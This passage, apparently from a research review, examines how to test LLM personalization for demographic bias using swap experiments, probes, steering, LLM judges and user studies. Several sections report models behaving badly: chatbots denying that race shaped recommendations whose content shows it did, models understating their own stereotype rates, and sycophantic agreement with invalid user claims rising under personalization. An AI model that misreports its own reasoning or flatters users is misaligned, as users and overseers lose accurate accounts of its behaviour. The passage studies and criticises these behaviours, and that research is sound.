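| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
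| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models were sensitive to gender beyond random variation. But they measured that variation only for Gemini, by running 500 cases twice, and found that 0.4% of the ratings changed. The third column suggests a different conclusion for some of the other models. With name, age and gender removed, the two prompts in a pair should be identical, so any difference in their ratings is noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, ratings differed about as often between these identical prompts as between the gender-swapped ones, or more often. Removing the patient's age may have added noise by making some cases harder to rate, but the swap's disagreement rate alone is weak evidence that these three models respond to gender.

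The direction of the differences is better evidence, because noise should favour neither sex. DeepSeek's ratings put the woman at a disadvantage in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%, a ratio of 2.15 and a net difference of 4.4 percentage points. The ratio fell to 1.00 when the identity details were removed. Gemini's net difference was 1.7 points.

The researchers also tested these two models by changing only the gender or only the name. The first change produced patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and the second replaced Keisha with another Black woman's name. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.57 when only the gender changed and 1.02 when only the name changed, so the stated gender affects its ratings even without a matching name. Gemini's ratios were 1.00 and 0.82, and women fared worse only when name and gender changed together. Young and Matthews infer that the two models show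 the same bias for different reasons.

That inference is less secure for Gemini. The researchers ran Gemini's extra tests through a different hosting service from the one they used for the original ratings, which served as the comparison. Changing the gender, changing the name and removing both each altered 18–19% of ratings, more than the 11.7% for the full swap. A difference between the services could explain why three different edits had nearly the same effect. It would also add changes unrelated to gender, which could pull the ratio toward 1.

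The name test also doesn't show how a gendered name by itself affects either model, because it replaced one woman's name with another's. To measure that, the researchers would need to give a female patient a man's name and leave her stated gender unchanged. Together with the other versions, this would complete a two-by-two design for name and gender.

### Is the effect as large as the real difference?

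Changing an attribute can have a reliable effect that is too small to matter, or a large one that matches how groups really differ. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared the effects of such changes with real differences among 263 Lithuanian employees, who had answered 68 questions about their attitudes to change at work, their engagement and their performance. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, then changed one fact in each profile and ran the models again.

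The table gives average effects over 12 scores, in standard deviations of the real employees' scores.

| Fact changed | Real difference between groups | Shift in the models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| University or secondary education | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Woman or man | None detected | 0.06 |

Many studies measure the effect of a swap with paired Cohen's *d*, which divides the average shift by how much the shift varies between people. A tiny effect can therefore have a large *d*. If a swap raises everyone's score by between 0.04 and 0.06 standard deviations, the paired *d* is very large because the shift hardly varies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest paired *d* for gender, 0.40, but its answers moved by only 0.10 of a human standard deviation.

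The paired measure is still useful for detecting noise. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė estimated from repeat runs that it averages about 0.09 even when nothing in the profile changes. For gender, seven of the 37 models scored below that and 20 scored above 0.15.

They describe the gender effect as unsupported by the human data, which is fair, but the data can't rule it out either. With about 200 women and 63 men, a measured difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.28 standard deviations, so a real difference of 0.06 would be too small to detect. The education comparison is also uncertain because only 15 respondents had secondary education.

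The close match for managers doesn't prove that the models have the effect right. Real managers may also differ from their colleagues in education, age and length of service, and those differences would contribute to the 0.46, whereas the swap changes only the job role. A fairer benchmark would be the difference between managers and otherwise similar non-managers, which could be smaller. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out a related problem with the education swap. Education is correlated with role and sector, so when it is changed, a model may respond as if other attributes had changed too.

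The profiles contained none of the person's own answers, so these results belong in the no-evidence row of the two-by-two table. They can't show how much the model would still rely on the demographic label once it had evidence from the user.

### When should the attribute change the answer?

Some answers should depend on the attribute. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and sorted them into three classes. A pair is "invariant" if both people should get the same advice, as with cooking instructions. It is "dependent" if the attribute changes what a correct answer contains, as when it affects a health risk or the user asks for notable female filmmakers. It is "agnostic" if the advice could reasonably be the same or different, as with advice before a blind date.

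GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 77% of the 1,144 pairs from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, as invariant, 8% as dependent and 15% as agnostic. It followed a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that such labels rest on contestable judgments about when demographics should matter.

The right answer can depend on demographics even when a question seems neutral. Weeber and colleagues used medical questions that doctors had checked for this problem. They still warn that extreme tiredness and nausea may be no emergency for most men but a sign of a heart attack for many women. A difference between the sexes can therefore be correct, but its direction has to make medical sense. In the triage study, DeepSeek's ratings for chest pain disadvantaged the woman in 91 pairs and the man in 10, a pattern that the warning about women's heart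 attacks doesn't support.

A single answer can contain both justified and unjustified changes, so a tester should score each change separately. A running plan for a 75-year-old might reasonably build up more slowly and suggest a medical check, but age is no reason to leave out technical detail the user asked for. For the dependent pairs, Demir and colleagues let the judge give a good mark for using the attribute only if it can point to a particular piece of advice or information that improves on what an attribute-blind answer would offer. Mentioning the user's gender or changing the pronouns doesn't count.

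Even a relevant attribute should matter less as the model gets more information about the person. Age is a reasonable basis for a cautious running plan if the assistant has no other information, so a rule that age must never matter would be wrong. But a history of ten years of marathons is much better evidence of a 75-year-old's fitness. A two-by-two test can check whether age affects the plan less when the model has such evidence.

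Ordinary training can widen the gap between demographic groups in a model's decisions. Demir and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on invariant pairs, rewarding answers that a reward model scored highly. The answers became more helpful, but the gap between groups grew on a test of yes-or-no decisions. The reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers when they were paired with the prompt they had been written for, so training encouraged the model to tailor its answers to the group even where the group was irrelevant. The researchers' alternative training methods slowed this growth but didn't prevent it.

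### Swaps that create implausible people

Some swaps describe people who can't exist. Young and Matthews left 22 cases without a gender-swapped version because complaints such as a pregnancy or a prostate problem make the swap clinically implausible. Age swaps can cause subtler contradictions. If a tester changes the first runner's age from 34 to 75 but her messages still mention her 60-year-old mother, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the age. Changing the mother's age too would fix the contradiction, but the test would then change two things.

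Some combinations are unusual but possible, such as a 75-year-old who wants short technical answers or a senior manager who never went to university. If a tester removes every combination that looks odd, the label and the evidence will support the same prediction in most of the remaining cases, and those cases can't show which one the model used. It is better to remove only the impossible combinations and report results for common and rare ones separately.

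Instead of inventing people, testers can find pairs of real users who differ in age but have given similar evidence about what they want. Every case is then plausible, and testers can check the model's predictions against what each person later chose. But real people also differ in ways that nobody recorded, so testers need many pairs and can no longer be sure that age caused any difference in the results.

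## How can one tell whether a model has guessed a user's group unprompted?

A tester can swap an age or sex that the prompt states, but many users never state either. A model can still guess their demographics from clues in what they write. Suppose the first runner has never given her age, sex or country, but her messages mention sports bras, a fifteen-year school reunion and the winters in Winnipeg. A model could infer from these details that she is a Canadian woman in her early thirties, and add the childcare tip on that basis.

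Names, dialect, hobbies and topics can all hint at a user's group, so a system can stereotype people without receiving a demographic profile. It may also keep its guess after the conversation ends. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's memory holds what users ask it to remember, as well as information the system picks out as potentially useful.

Testers can look for a guess in three ways, which often give different results. They can ask the model about the user, train a probe (a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the model's internal activity), or check whether the output changes in the direction the guess would suggest.

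### Three tests on the same conversations

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used all three on 14,000 scripted conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated user introduced themselves and then, over six rounds, asked for advice related to foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations, every item was stereotypical of one group, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men. Others used neutral items such as bread and water. The study covered 13 groups, defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status.

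A probe takes the numbers that represent the text at one layer of the model, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each group. The researchers trained this probe only on introductions that either stated the user's group or gave no information about it. If they had trained it on conversations in which Asian users discuss miso soup, it might have learned to detect soup. When this probe outputs "Asian" for a conversation about miso soup, the model's internal activity resembles its activity for a user who has said they are Asian.

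When users never mentioned their race, the probe detected "Asian" in Gemma's internal state in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%. But when users asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers. Indirect questions revealed more. For example, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture.

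So a tester who only asked directly would have missed nearly all of these guesses. But the probe may pick up a guess that the model didn't make while recommending food, because the researchers added the sentence "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, before each reading. The probe's readings can also drift. In neutral conversations, they settled on "child" for Llama and Gemma, although nothing suggested that the user was one. Without the neutral conversations for comparison, a tester could mistake this drift for a guess about the user.

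### When users have said who they are

The same study tested whether stereotypical items could override what users had said about themselves. Llama mostly kept the stated group, but the probe detected the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma did worse. The probe detected the stereotyped group in 56–74% of its conversations with non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, and the stated group in only 24–39%.

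Some of this appeared in the output. When the items clashed with the stated gender, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often in its answers to indirect questions. The other two models showed no consistent increase.

Guesses can also persist in stored memory. In a small pilot with two invented users, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them.

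Researchers can test whether a guess can affect the answers by steering the model, which means changing its internal activity, and seeing what it writes. Neplenbroek and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights for the user's stated group, and the models then mentioned that group more often, despite the stereotypical items. But when users had stated no group, steering toward "no information" made answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more.

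Steering shows what a pattern of activity can do when amplified, not necessarily what it normally does. The pattern may also contain more than the guess about the user's group. *It's How You Ask* (2026) derives a steering direction from the difference between prompts written in styles associated with women and with men. A small push toward the women's style made the outputs hedge more, and a large one made them incoherent. The model could have been imitating the style of the prompts without guessing anyone's gender. Random pushes of the same size help rule out effects that any disturbance would cause, and *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) includes them in its steering tests.

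### Real conversations give weaker clues

Few people discuss six stereotypical items in a row. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used conversations by real people, including 8,011 from PRISM. They asked a large recent model, Kimi K2.6, to choose the user's group for each of seven attributes after reading one conversation. It did better than always naming the most common group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity it scored 68.4, below the 73.2 from that baseline. Probes on two smaller models generally beat simple baselines by a small margin in some later layers.

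These results show that the models' guesses were often wrong, but not that the models didn't guess. A model that mistakes a man for a woman can still apply stereotypes about women to him.

The researchers therefore also looked at the output. They added questions to the real conversations, such as what starting salary to ask for in a given job, and compared the answers different users got. This table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma 3 12B recommended to two PRISM users.

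| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

The gap between two users grows by about $180 when their topics differ, but by at most $14 when their groups differ. Most of the gap remains even when they share the same topic and group, so other features of the conversations must matter more than either.

Differences between groups can also come from the topics they discuss. Younger people in PRISM talked about job searches more often, and conversations about job searches led to lower salary recommendations. A model could therefore recommend slightly lower salaries to younger users without guessing their age. To tell whether the topic or a demographic guess caused the difference, a tester has to compare people from different groups who discuss the same topic.

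A model's guess about a user's group may predict its answers better than the user's real group does. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* asked three models whether each user was Black, White or of unknown race. The models answered "Black" less than 2% of the time when given real conversations by Black users. Across all types of cue, though, the race a model inferred generally predicted its advice better than the race the cue was meant to convey. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the estimated effects were $1,239 for the inferred race and $238 for the cued race.

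The study also found that a model's output can change without a visible guess. OLMo 2 never answered "Black" when prompts used African American dialect, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. The study concludes that a cue can affect behaviour through its language alone. That is plausible, but the evidence that OLMo 2 made no guess comes from asking it, and asking missed most of the guesses in the scripted conversations. A probe could check whether OLMo 2 had made a guess that its answers didn't reveal.

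### Does the guess change recommendations?

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 synthetic requests to seven chatbots, asking for universities or neighbourhoods to consider. Some users stated their race. Others wrote in a dialect associated with a racial group, or mentioned something associated with one, such as an organization they volunteered with. The researchers used official US statistics to calculate what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's group.

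Stating a race had the largest effect. Mentioning an associated organization or interest had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. The shift toward the user's group shows that these details affect the model's answers, but the shift could occur without the model inferring race. Someone who volunteers with an organization serving Black communities may want to live near those communities, whatever their own race. The chatbots had also suggested the associated details, which the researchers then filtered, so the test used associations the models were already known to make.

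This kind of test can miss a guess that matches the model's default. Recommendations for White users hardly differed from those for users who gave no clue to their race, so a guess of "White" would have barely changed the output.

The researchers also asked each chatbot afterwards whether race had influenced its recommendations. When users had given only indirect clues, the chatbots said yes in at most 7.7% of cases. Their denials were unreliable. When GPT-4o denied any influence to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to them were 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the prompt contained no clue. These are averages, so many individual denials may have been true.

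Self-reports are also unreliable for choosing between models. Sun and colleagues had 12 models check their own claims about users for stereotypes and inventions. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13.0%, but an independent judge model gave it the highest, 48.7%.

A model can also guess a user's group from their political views. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They put the opinions in either ChatGPT's memory or its custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves, then asked eight questions in new chats.

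When the Republican persona used custom instructions and asked how to improve America, one of ChatGPT's three suggestions was to secure the border and reform immigration. None of the persona's four opinions concerned immigration, so ChatGPT appears to have guessed a view that often accompanies them. Its answers to requests for recent news and scientific developments showed no clear political pattern.

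The study is small, with one answer to most questions in each condition, so chance could explain some differences. The researchers measured overlap as the share of distinct words that two answers have in common. For the Republican persona, answers based on memory and on custom instructions overlapped by 0.23 on average, about the same as the Republican and Democratic answers based on memory (0.24). Word overlap therefore provides little evidence of a political effect, and the unrequested immigration policy is more convincing.

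### A model can encode a group and barely use it

A successful probe shows that a model contains information about the user's group, but the model may not use that information when it answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) distinguished between containing the information and using it, with survey data from the Pew Research Center and an older open-weight model, Mistral-7B. The prompts stated each identity outright, so the study tested how the model uses a known group, not whether it can infer one.

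Robbani took 169 groups defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and measured how much each pair of groups differed in their real survey answers and how much the model's internal activity differed between them. Groups with similar answers tended to produce similar activity. At the best locations in the model, the two sets of differences had a correlation of up to 0.63, even after correcting for having searched 1,089 locations.

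The model's answers hardly reflected this. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved its predictions toward the new group's real answers by about 0.004 on average, less than 2% of its total error of about 0.37. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the shift was 3.9% of the error. On one question, where two age groups' real answers differed by 11 points, the same replacement moved the prediction by 1.7 points.

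The measure counts only movement toward the new group's real answers, so the predictions may have changed by more than 2% in other directions. The result also may not hold for other models. In the survey comparison by Chen and colleagues, newer models relied on political views far more than they should have.

Next, Robbani used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one identity's prompt into another's. At the layer chosen in advance, patching had the clearest effect for groups defined by race and political ideology, where the internal activity matched real opinions relatively poorly. For groups defined by age and party, where the match was among the best, no effect survived correction for multiple tests. With only 12 pairs of identities in each category, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

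A probe can look successful while extracting little information about the group. One probe, trained to predict groups' survey answers, came 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model's own answers did. But averaging other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still. On any one question, the probe's predictions barely separated groups that gave higher answers from groups that gave lower ones, so most of its advantage came from predicting how people in general answer. A probe should therefore be compared with a baseline that ignores the group, just as a personalized model should be compared with a demographic baseline.

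### Users who defy their group's pattern

If a user wants what is typical of their group, a model that has learned the person and one that has guessed from the group will make the same prediction. Telling the models apart therefore requires users whose preferences differ from the group's. Suppose 80% of a group want gentle encouragement and 20% want just the plan. The table shows how often three hypothetical models would be right.

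| Model | Users who fit the pattern | Users who defy it | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the group's pattern | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Uses evidence about the person | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Always predicts the opposite | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The first two models score the same on average, but only the one that uses personal evidence helps any of the users who don't fit the group pattern. Those users are the most informative test cases, but a test set of only these users would be misleading. The group guess would score 0% on it despite being right for 80% of people, and the model that always predicts the opposite would score best.

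On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of user, each fixed rule would score 50% and the model that uses personal evidence would score 72.5%. Such a set detects reliance on either rule but doesn't estimate average performance. To estimate that, the tester has to report accuracy separately for each kind of user and weight the two figures by how common each kind really is.

In PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues found that models were less accurate on preferences that ran against a stereotype. *The Personalization Mirage* appears to show the reverse. Sun and colleagues divided their 150 invented users equally into those who fit stereotypes, those who defied them and a neutral group. The models made 143,616 claims about these users, based on three facts about each. The judge classed 44.8% of the claims about users who fit stereotypes as stereotypes or inventions, compared with 43.9% for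 the neutral group and 37.0% for users who defied stereotypes. All 12 models made fewer such claims about users who defied stereotypes than about those who fit them.

The results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Jiang and colleagues counted correct predictions, whereas Sun and colleagues counted claims that went beyond the evidence, including true ones. A model can make fewer unsupported claims about unusual people and still predict their preferences less accurately.

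Stereotypes made up 7.6% of claims about people who defied them, compared with 12.7% for people who fit them. The models saw only three facts from each profile, so those facts probably explain the lower rate. One man mentioned teaching small children, knitting a scarf and lifting 500 pounds. No familiar type fits all three, so a model has fewer assumptions to add. The judge may also have found stereotypes harder to recognize when the facts suggested different types of people.

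Some tasks encouraged guessing. Stereotypes and inventions accounted for 57.8% of claims when the user asked the model to describe their home, but 27.0% when they asked for a birthday gift. The gift result is better evidence of unprompted guessing, because a model can choose a gift from the interests the user has mentioned.

The same man shows why a tester has to specify the group. Lifting weights may be unusual for a kindergarten teacher, but it fits a common stereotype of men, while knitting fits the stereotype of his job better than that of his sex. A model that predicted his weightlifting could have learned it from him or guessed it from his sex, so asking about weightlifting is useful only for ruling out a guess from his job.

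With real people, the tester should use one set of answers to identify those who defy their group's pattern and a different set to score the model, so that one-off unusual answers don't count against the model.

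## What can user studies show that automatic scoring cannot?

The first runner can compare two running plans and say that she prefers the one without explanations. Anyone else, including an LLM judge, has to infer this from information about her. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) calls the user's own verdict first-person evaluation and an outsider's verdict third-person evaluation. Like the strangers who write some benchmark answer keys, an outsider who has only her age, sex and country may make the same demographic guess as the model and reward it.

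### How well can an outsider judge for the user?

Dong and colleagues tested LLM judges against real people's answers. Each judge read a person's profile and two possible responses, then picked the one the person had preferred or given. It also rated its certainty from 1 to 100, with 80 as the threshold for high certainty. The table shows how often GPT-4, the best judge overall, agreed with the person, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

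| Data | Agreement, all cases | Share of cases with high certainty | Agreement in those cases | Agreement in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (chatbot answers) | 72.8% | 12% | 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA (US opinion surveys) | 63.5% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Empathetic Conversations (reactions to upsetting news) | 59.1% | 1% | 100% | 59% |

GPT-4 scored 94.6% on a fourth dataset, which raised its average from 65% to 72.5%. The right answer in that dataset openly reflected something in the profile, and the researchers doubt that the task tests personalization.

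When GPT-4 was allowed to express uncertainty, its confident verdicts were more reliable, but there were few of them. They may also be cases where most people want the same thing. On PRISM, GPT-4 agreed with users 72.7% of the time even when the profile contained only its least important feature, so most of its accuracy probably came from recognizing answers that people in general prefer. On OpinionQA, accuracy was about 4.6 points higher with the full profile than with only the least important feature.

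On 300 of the OpinionQA questions, the majority vote of three crowd workers matched the person's own answer 63.3% of the time, about the same as GPT-4's 62.3%. Part of the difficulty was therefore that the profiles didn't contain enough information to predict the answers.

Later tests report much higher agreement, but they compare the LLM judge with people other than the user. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases, after the annotators had seen the same user profile. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports 97.5% agreement over 2,830 pairs of responses when the judge and the annotators both scored against written personal rubrics. These figures show that LLMs and people interpret a profile or a rubric in much the same way, but both can still be wrong about the user.

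To find out how often that happens, researchers need first-person and third-person ratings of the same conversations. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected both, asking three outsiders to rate each dialogue as if they were the user in it.

### Where human and LLM judges disagree

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared LLMs with human annotators at three stages of personalization: extracting lasting facts about a user from past conversations, selecting the facts relevant to a new request, and writing a response that uses them. The study used 550 real chatbot conversations by 50 people from WildChat, a public dataset.

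The first stage was harder with real conversations than with synthetic ones. Annotators doubted or rejected a further 22% of the extracted facts. GPT-5.4 classified more than half of the doubtful facts as overgeneralizations from narrow evidence. For example, one model extracted the fact that the user was learning French from a single translation request.

At the second stage, three annotators and five LLMs judged whether each of 3,969 facts should affect the answer to a particular request. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while the LLMs marked 40–60%. More than 60% of the facts that an LLM marked as relevant were irrelevant according to the majority of annotators. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

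In the third stage, the LLMs wrote responses using only facts the human majority had found relevant. The annotators then compared each personalized response with a generic one, without knowing which was which, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic response) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one). They rated 54.6% of the personalized responses equal to or worse than the generic ones. The average rating was slightly above the neutral 3, so personalization helped a little overall. With only 80 pairs of responses, the 54.6% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

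| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every LLM judge rated the personalized responses higher than people did. Llama gave the highest ratings, but its ratings also correlated most strongly with the human ones. The correlations look low partly because the annotators often disagreed with one another. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.325, so a fourth annotator's ratings would probably correlate at only about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best LLM judges' correlations were not far below 0.44.

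Several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". For human annotators, the difference was only 0.03 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such responses 0.39 points lower. The responses with and without these mentions may also have differed in other ways, so adding or removing the phrase in the same response would be a cleaner test.

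The human annotators were three people recruited online, not the users themselves. They read a list of facts about a stranger and said which response they preferred in light of each fact. The requests came from another dataset, so the WildChat users had never made them. The study shows that LLM judges differ from human outsiders, but it doesn't show what the users would have thought of the responses.

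### A response can score well by sounding familiar

In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 prompts twice, first normally and then as if it knew the user well, although it had no information about any user. An LLM judge's average score for personalization rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, while its score for overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. The rise was much smaller, from 4.87 to 5.48, when the judge had a randomly chosen list of user traits to compare the response with.

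Their benchmark prevents this bias from helping a model on average. Each invented user writes prompts with a certain trait, such as enthusiasm, and a random table determines which styles of answer people with that trait prefer:

*score = sum over styles of (user's preference for the style × judge's rating of the style)*

Enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next. If the judge overrates how persuasive an answer is, the error raises the score in one run and lowers it in the other. A model that doesn't use the user's history therefore scores zero on average, whatever the judge's biases. Stereotypes about enthusiastic people don't help it either, because the preferences are random.

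The benchmark still doesn't require a model to learn an individual. By default, each user has one of ten traits or its opposite, so a system can do well by recognizing which of 20 types a new user belongs to, as with PersonalLLM's simulated users. The benchmark also includes no feedback from real people on whether the answers suited them.

### What do people get from their own chatbots?

In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared the personalization people want with what they receive. In spring 2025, they surveyed 1,200 people in the United States about 60 kinds of request. 66% wanted a personalized answer about what to cook for dinner, but only 21% wanted one about Python code. The researchers also had 800 people put standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, a method three of them also used for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*.

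Chatbots stereotyped real account holders much less than simulated users. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and to 6% of the White ones. In real accounts, ChatGPT recommended it to one of 400 people, half of whom were Black. Most differences between groups in real accounts were not statistically significant. The exceptions were all differences by gender, in haircut suggestions from both ChatGPT and Gemini and in Gemini's suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods.

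A test that states the user's identity can therefore produce much larger group differences than people encounter in practice. But the chatbots may not have had information about many users' race, so race might still affect their answers when they do have it. The answers also weren't always tailored to the individual. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people.

Wang and colleagues conclude that chatbots mostly personalize more than users want, with cuisines and dating apps as exceptions. They measure personalization as the share of a person's recommendations that fall outside the five most common ones, so a chatbot that chose films at random would count as highly personalized. They then compare this share with the percentage of people who want personalization, which is a different quantity.

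Participants' information about themselves reveals some errors that a measure of variety would miss. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. Participants also changed their minds about personalization. After reviewing what ChatGPT had stored about them, 91% said they would use its memory in future, but by the end of the study only 26% chose to keep it on. Privacy may explain this better than poor recommendations do, since participants mentioned it most often as a drawback.

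Black respondents worried more than White respondents, and women more than men, about both being stereotyped and getting generic answers. The researchers call this a double bind, because turning personalization off to avoid stereotyping makes the answers more generic.

### Comparing a model's decisions with the user's own

For some tasks, users can make the decision themselves before they see the model's choice. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people to describe their attitude to privacy and then decide whether phone apps could use things like their location or contacts. Models made each of these 14,682 decisions both with and without the person's description.

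Adding the description raised GPT-4o's agreement with the person's own decisions from 66.5% to 70.4%, and Mistral Medium 3's from 67.4% to 69.9%. The effect varied widely between people. With GPT-4o, the average gain was 4.0 points, but agreement rose by 54.6 points for one person and fell by 33.3 for another. Some of the people for whom agreement fell had written strong statements that their own decisions contradicted.

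Some of the average gain may not be personal. The error rates imply that GPT-4o refused access about 8 percentage points more often when it had a description. This prevented many errors where it would have allowed something the user refused, but added some where it refused something the user allowed. Reading anyone's thoughts about privacy might make a model more cautious, so the test needs a condition where the model gets a stranger's description. The test also lacks a demographic baseline, although the researchers had recorded age and gender.

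Participants later saw some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons. In 611 cases where the model had disagreed with them, they accepted its decision 48.6% of the time and rejected it 42.1% of the time. They accepted 59.8% of its decisions when it was stricter than they had been, but 27.3% when it was more permissive. Participants may have realized they had missed something, or the reasons may just have been persuasive, and Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. If researchers ask for users' verdicts only after showing them the model's reasons, they can count a decision as personalized when the user was only persuaded to accept it.

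People can even revise their view of themselves. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants compared their own ratings of their communication style with an AI's. In 24% of the evaluations, they looked for a middle ground between the two.

### Why is satisfaction also a proxy?

Users know their own preferences best, but their ratings can still mislead. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave everyone in a group the same vague personality description and presented it as personal. They rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average, according to *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, which repeated the test with psychology students and found an average above 80 out of 100. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, researchers told participants that an algorithm had produced their reports, which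 were all identical. The participants rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

*Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* gives two reasons for this effect. People accept a description that feels personally meaningful, and they readily believe flattering things about themselves. An assistant could exploit both by telling each runner, "You like to know why something works, but you don't like to waste time." Both women might find this perceptive, although they want opposite things.

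Users' expectations can also affect their judgments. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes experiments in which players found a game more immersive if researchers had falsely told them that it adapted its difficulty to their performance. A user who knows which response is personalized may likewise prefer it because they expect it to be better.

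Agreeing with users is another way to please them, though its effect on their choices is usually modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In the Chatbot Arena dataset, the gap reached 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships.

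Personalization makes inappropriate agreement more likely. Across 14 models, placing the user's profile directly before the question raised the rate of such agreement by 7.0 points. Conversations from a different persona also raised it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an automated test of 13 models, likewise found that profiles and stored memories increased both flattery and irrelevant personal references. A user may therefore rate a response more highly because it agrees with them, even if the model has learned nothing about them.

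Ratings can also miss a real effect. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalizing an AI's advice to the user's context changed people's decisions. But of the eight ratings they gave the AI, only how influenced they felt changed significantly.

These problems make a win over a generic response hard to interpret. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 choices that the system learned from. In another 15 comparisons, they preferred its personalized answers to GPT-4o's 67% of the time. In a preliminary study for *FSPO* (2025), participants preferred personalized answers to those of two baselines 68% and 72% of the time. But in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people preferred personalized responses 62% of the time even though the responses were made for synthetic personas that the participants knew nothing about. Those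 responses may simply have been better for most people. The studies used different systems and tasks, so the gap between 62% and 67% doesn't measure personal fit. To measure that, the same people would have to compare responses made for them with responses made for someone else.

### A blinded comparison of four responses

A study could do this as follows:

1. Each participant supplies a demographic profile and a history of real conversations, and agrees that the researchers may use the history, without identifying details, to generate responses for others.
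2. The researchers pair each participant with a stranger from the same demographic group whose history covers similar topics.
3. The participant writes 15 new requests and, before seeing any response, notes what a good answer to each would contain.
4. One model answers each request four times, using no information, the demographic profile, the profile plus the stranger's history, and the profile plus the participant's own history.
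5. The participant ranks the four responses in random order, without labels, by which they would most like to receive.
6. A few weeks later, the participant ranks some of the same responses again.

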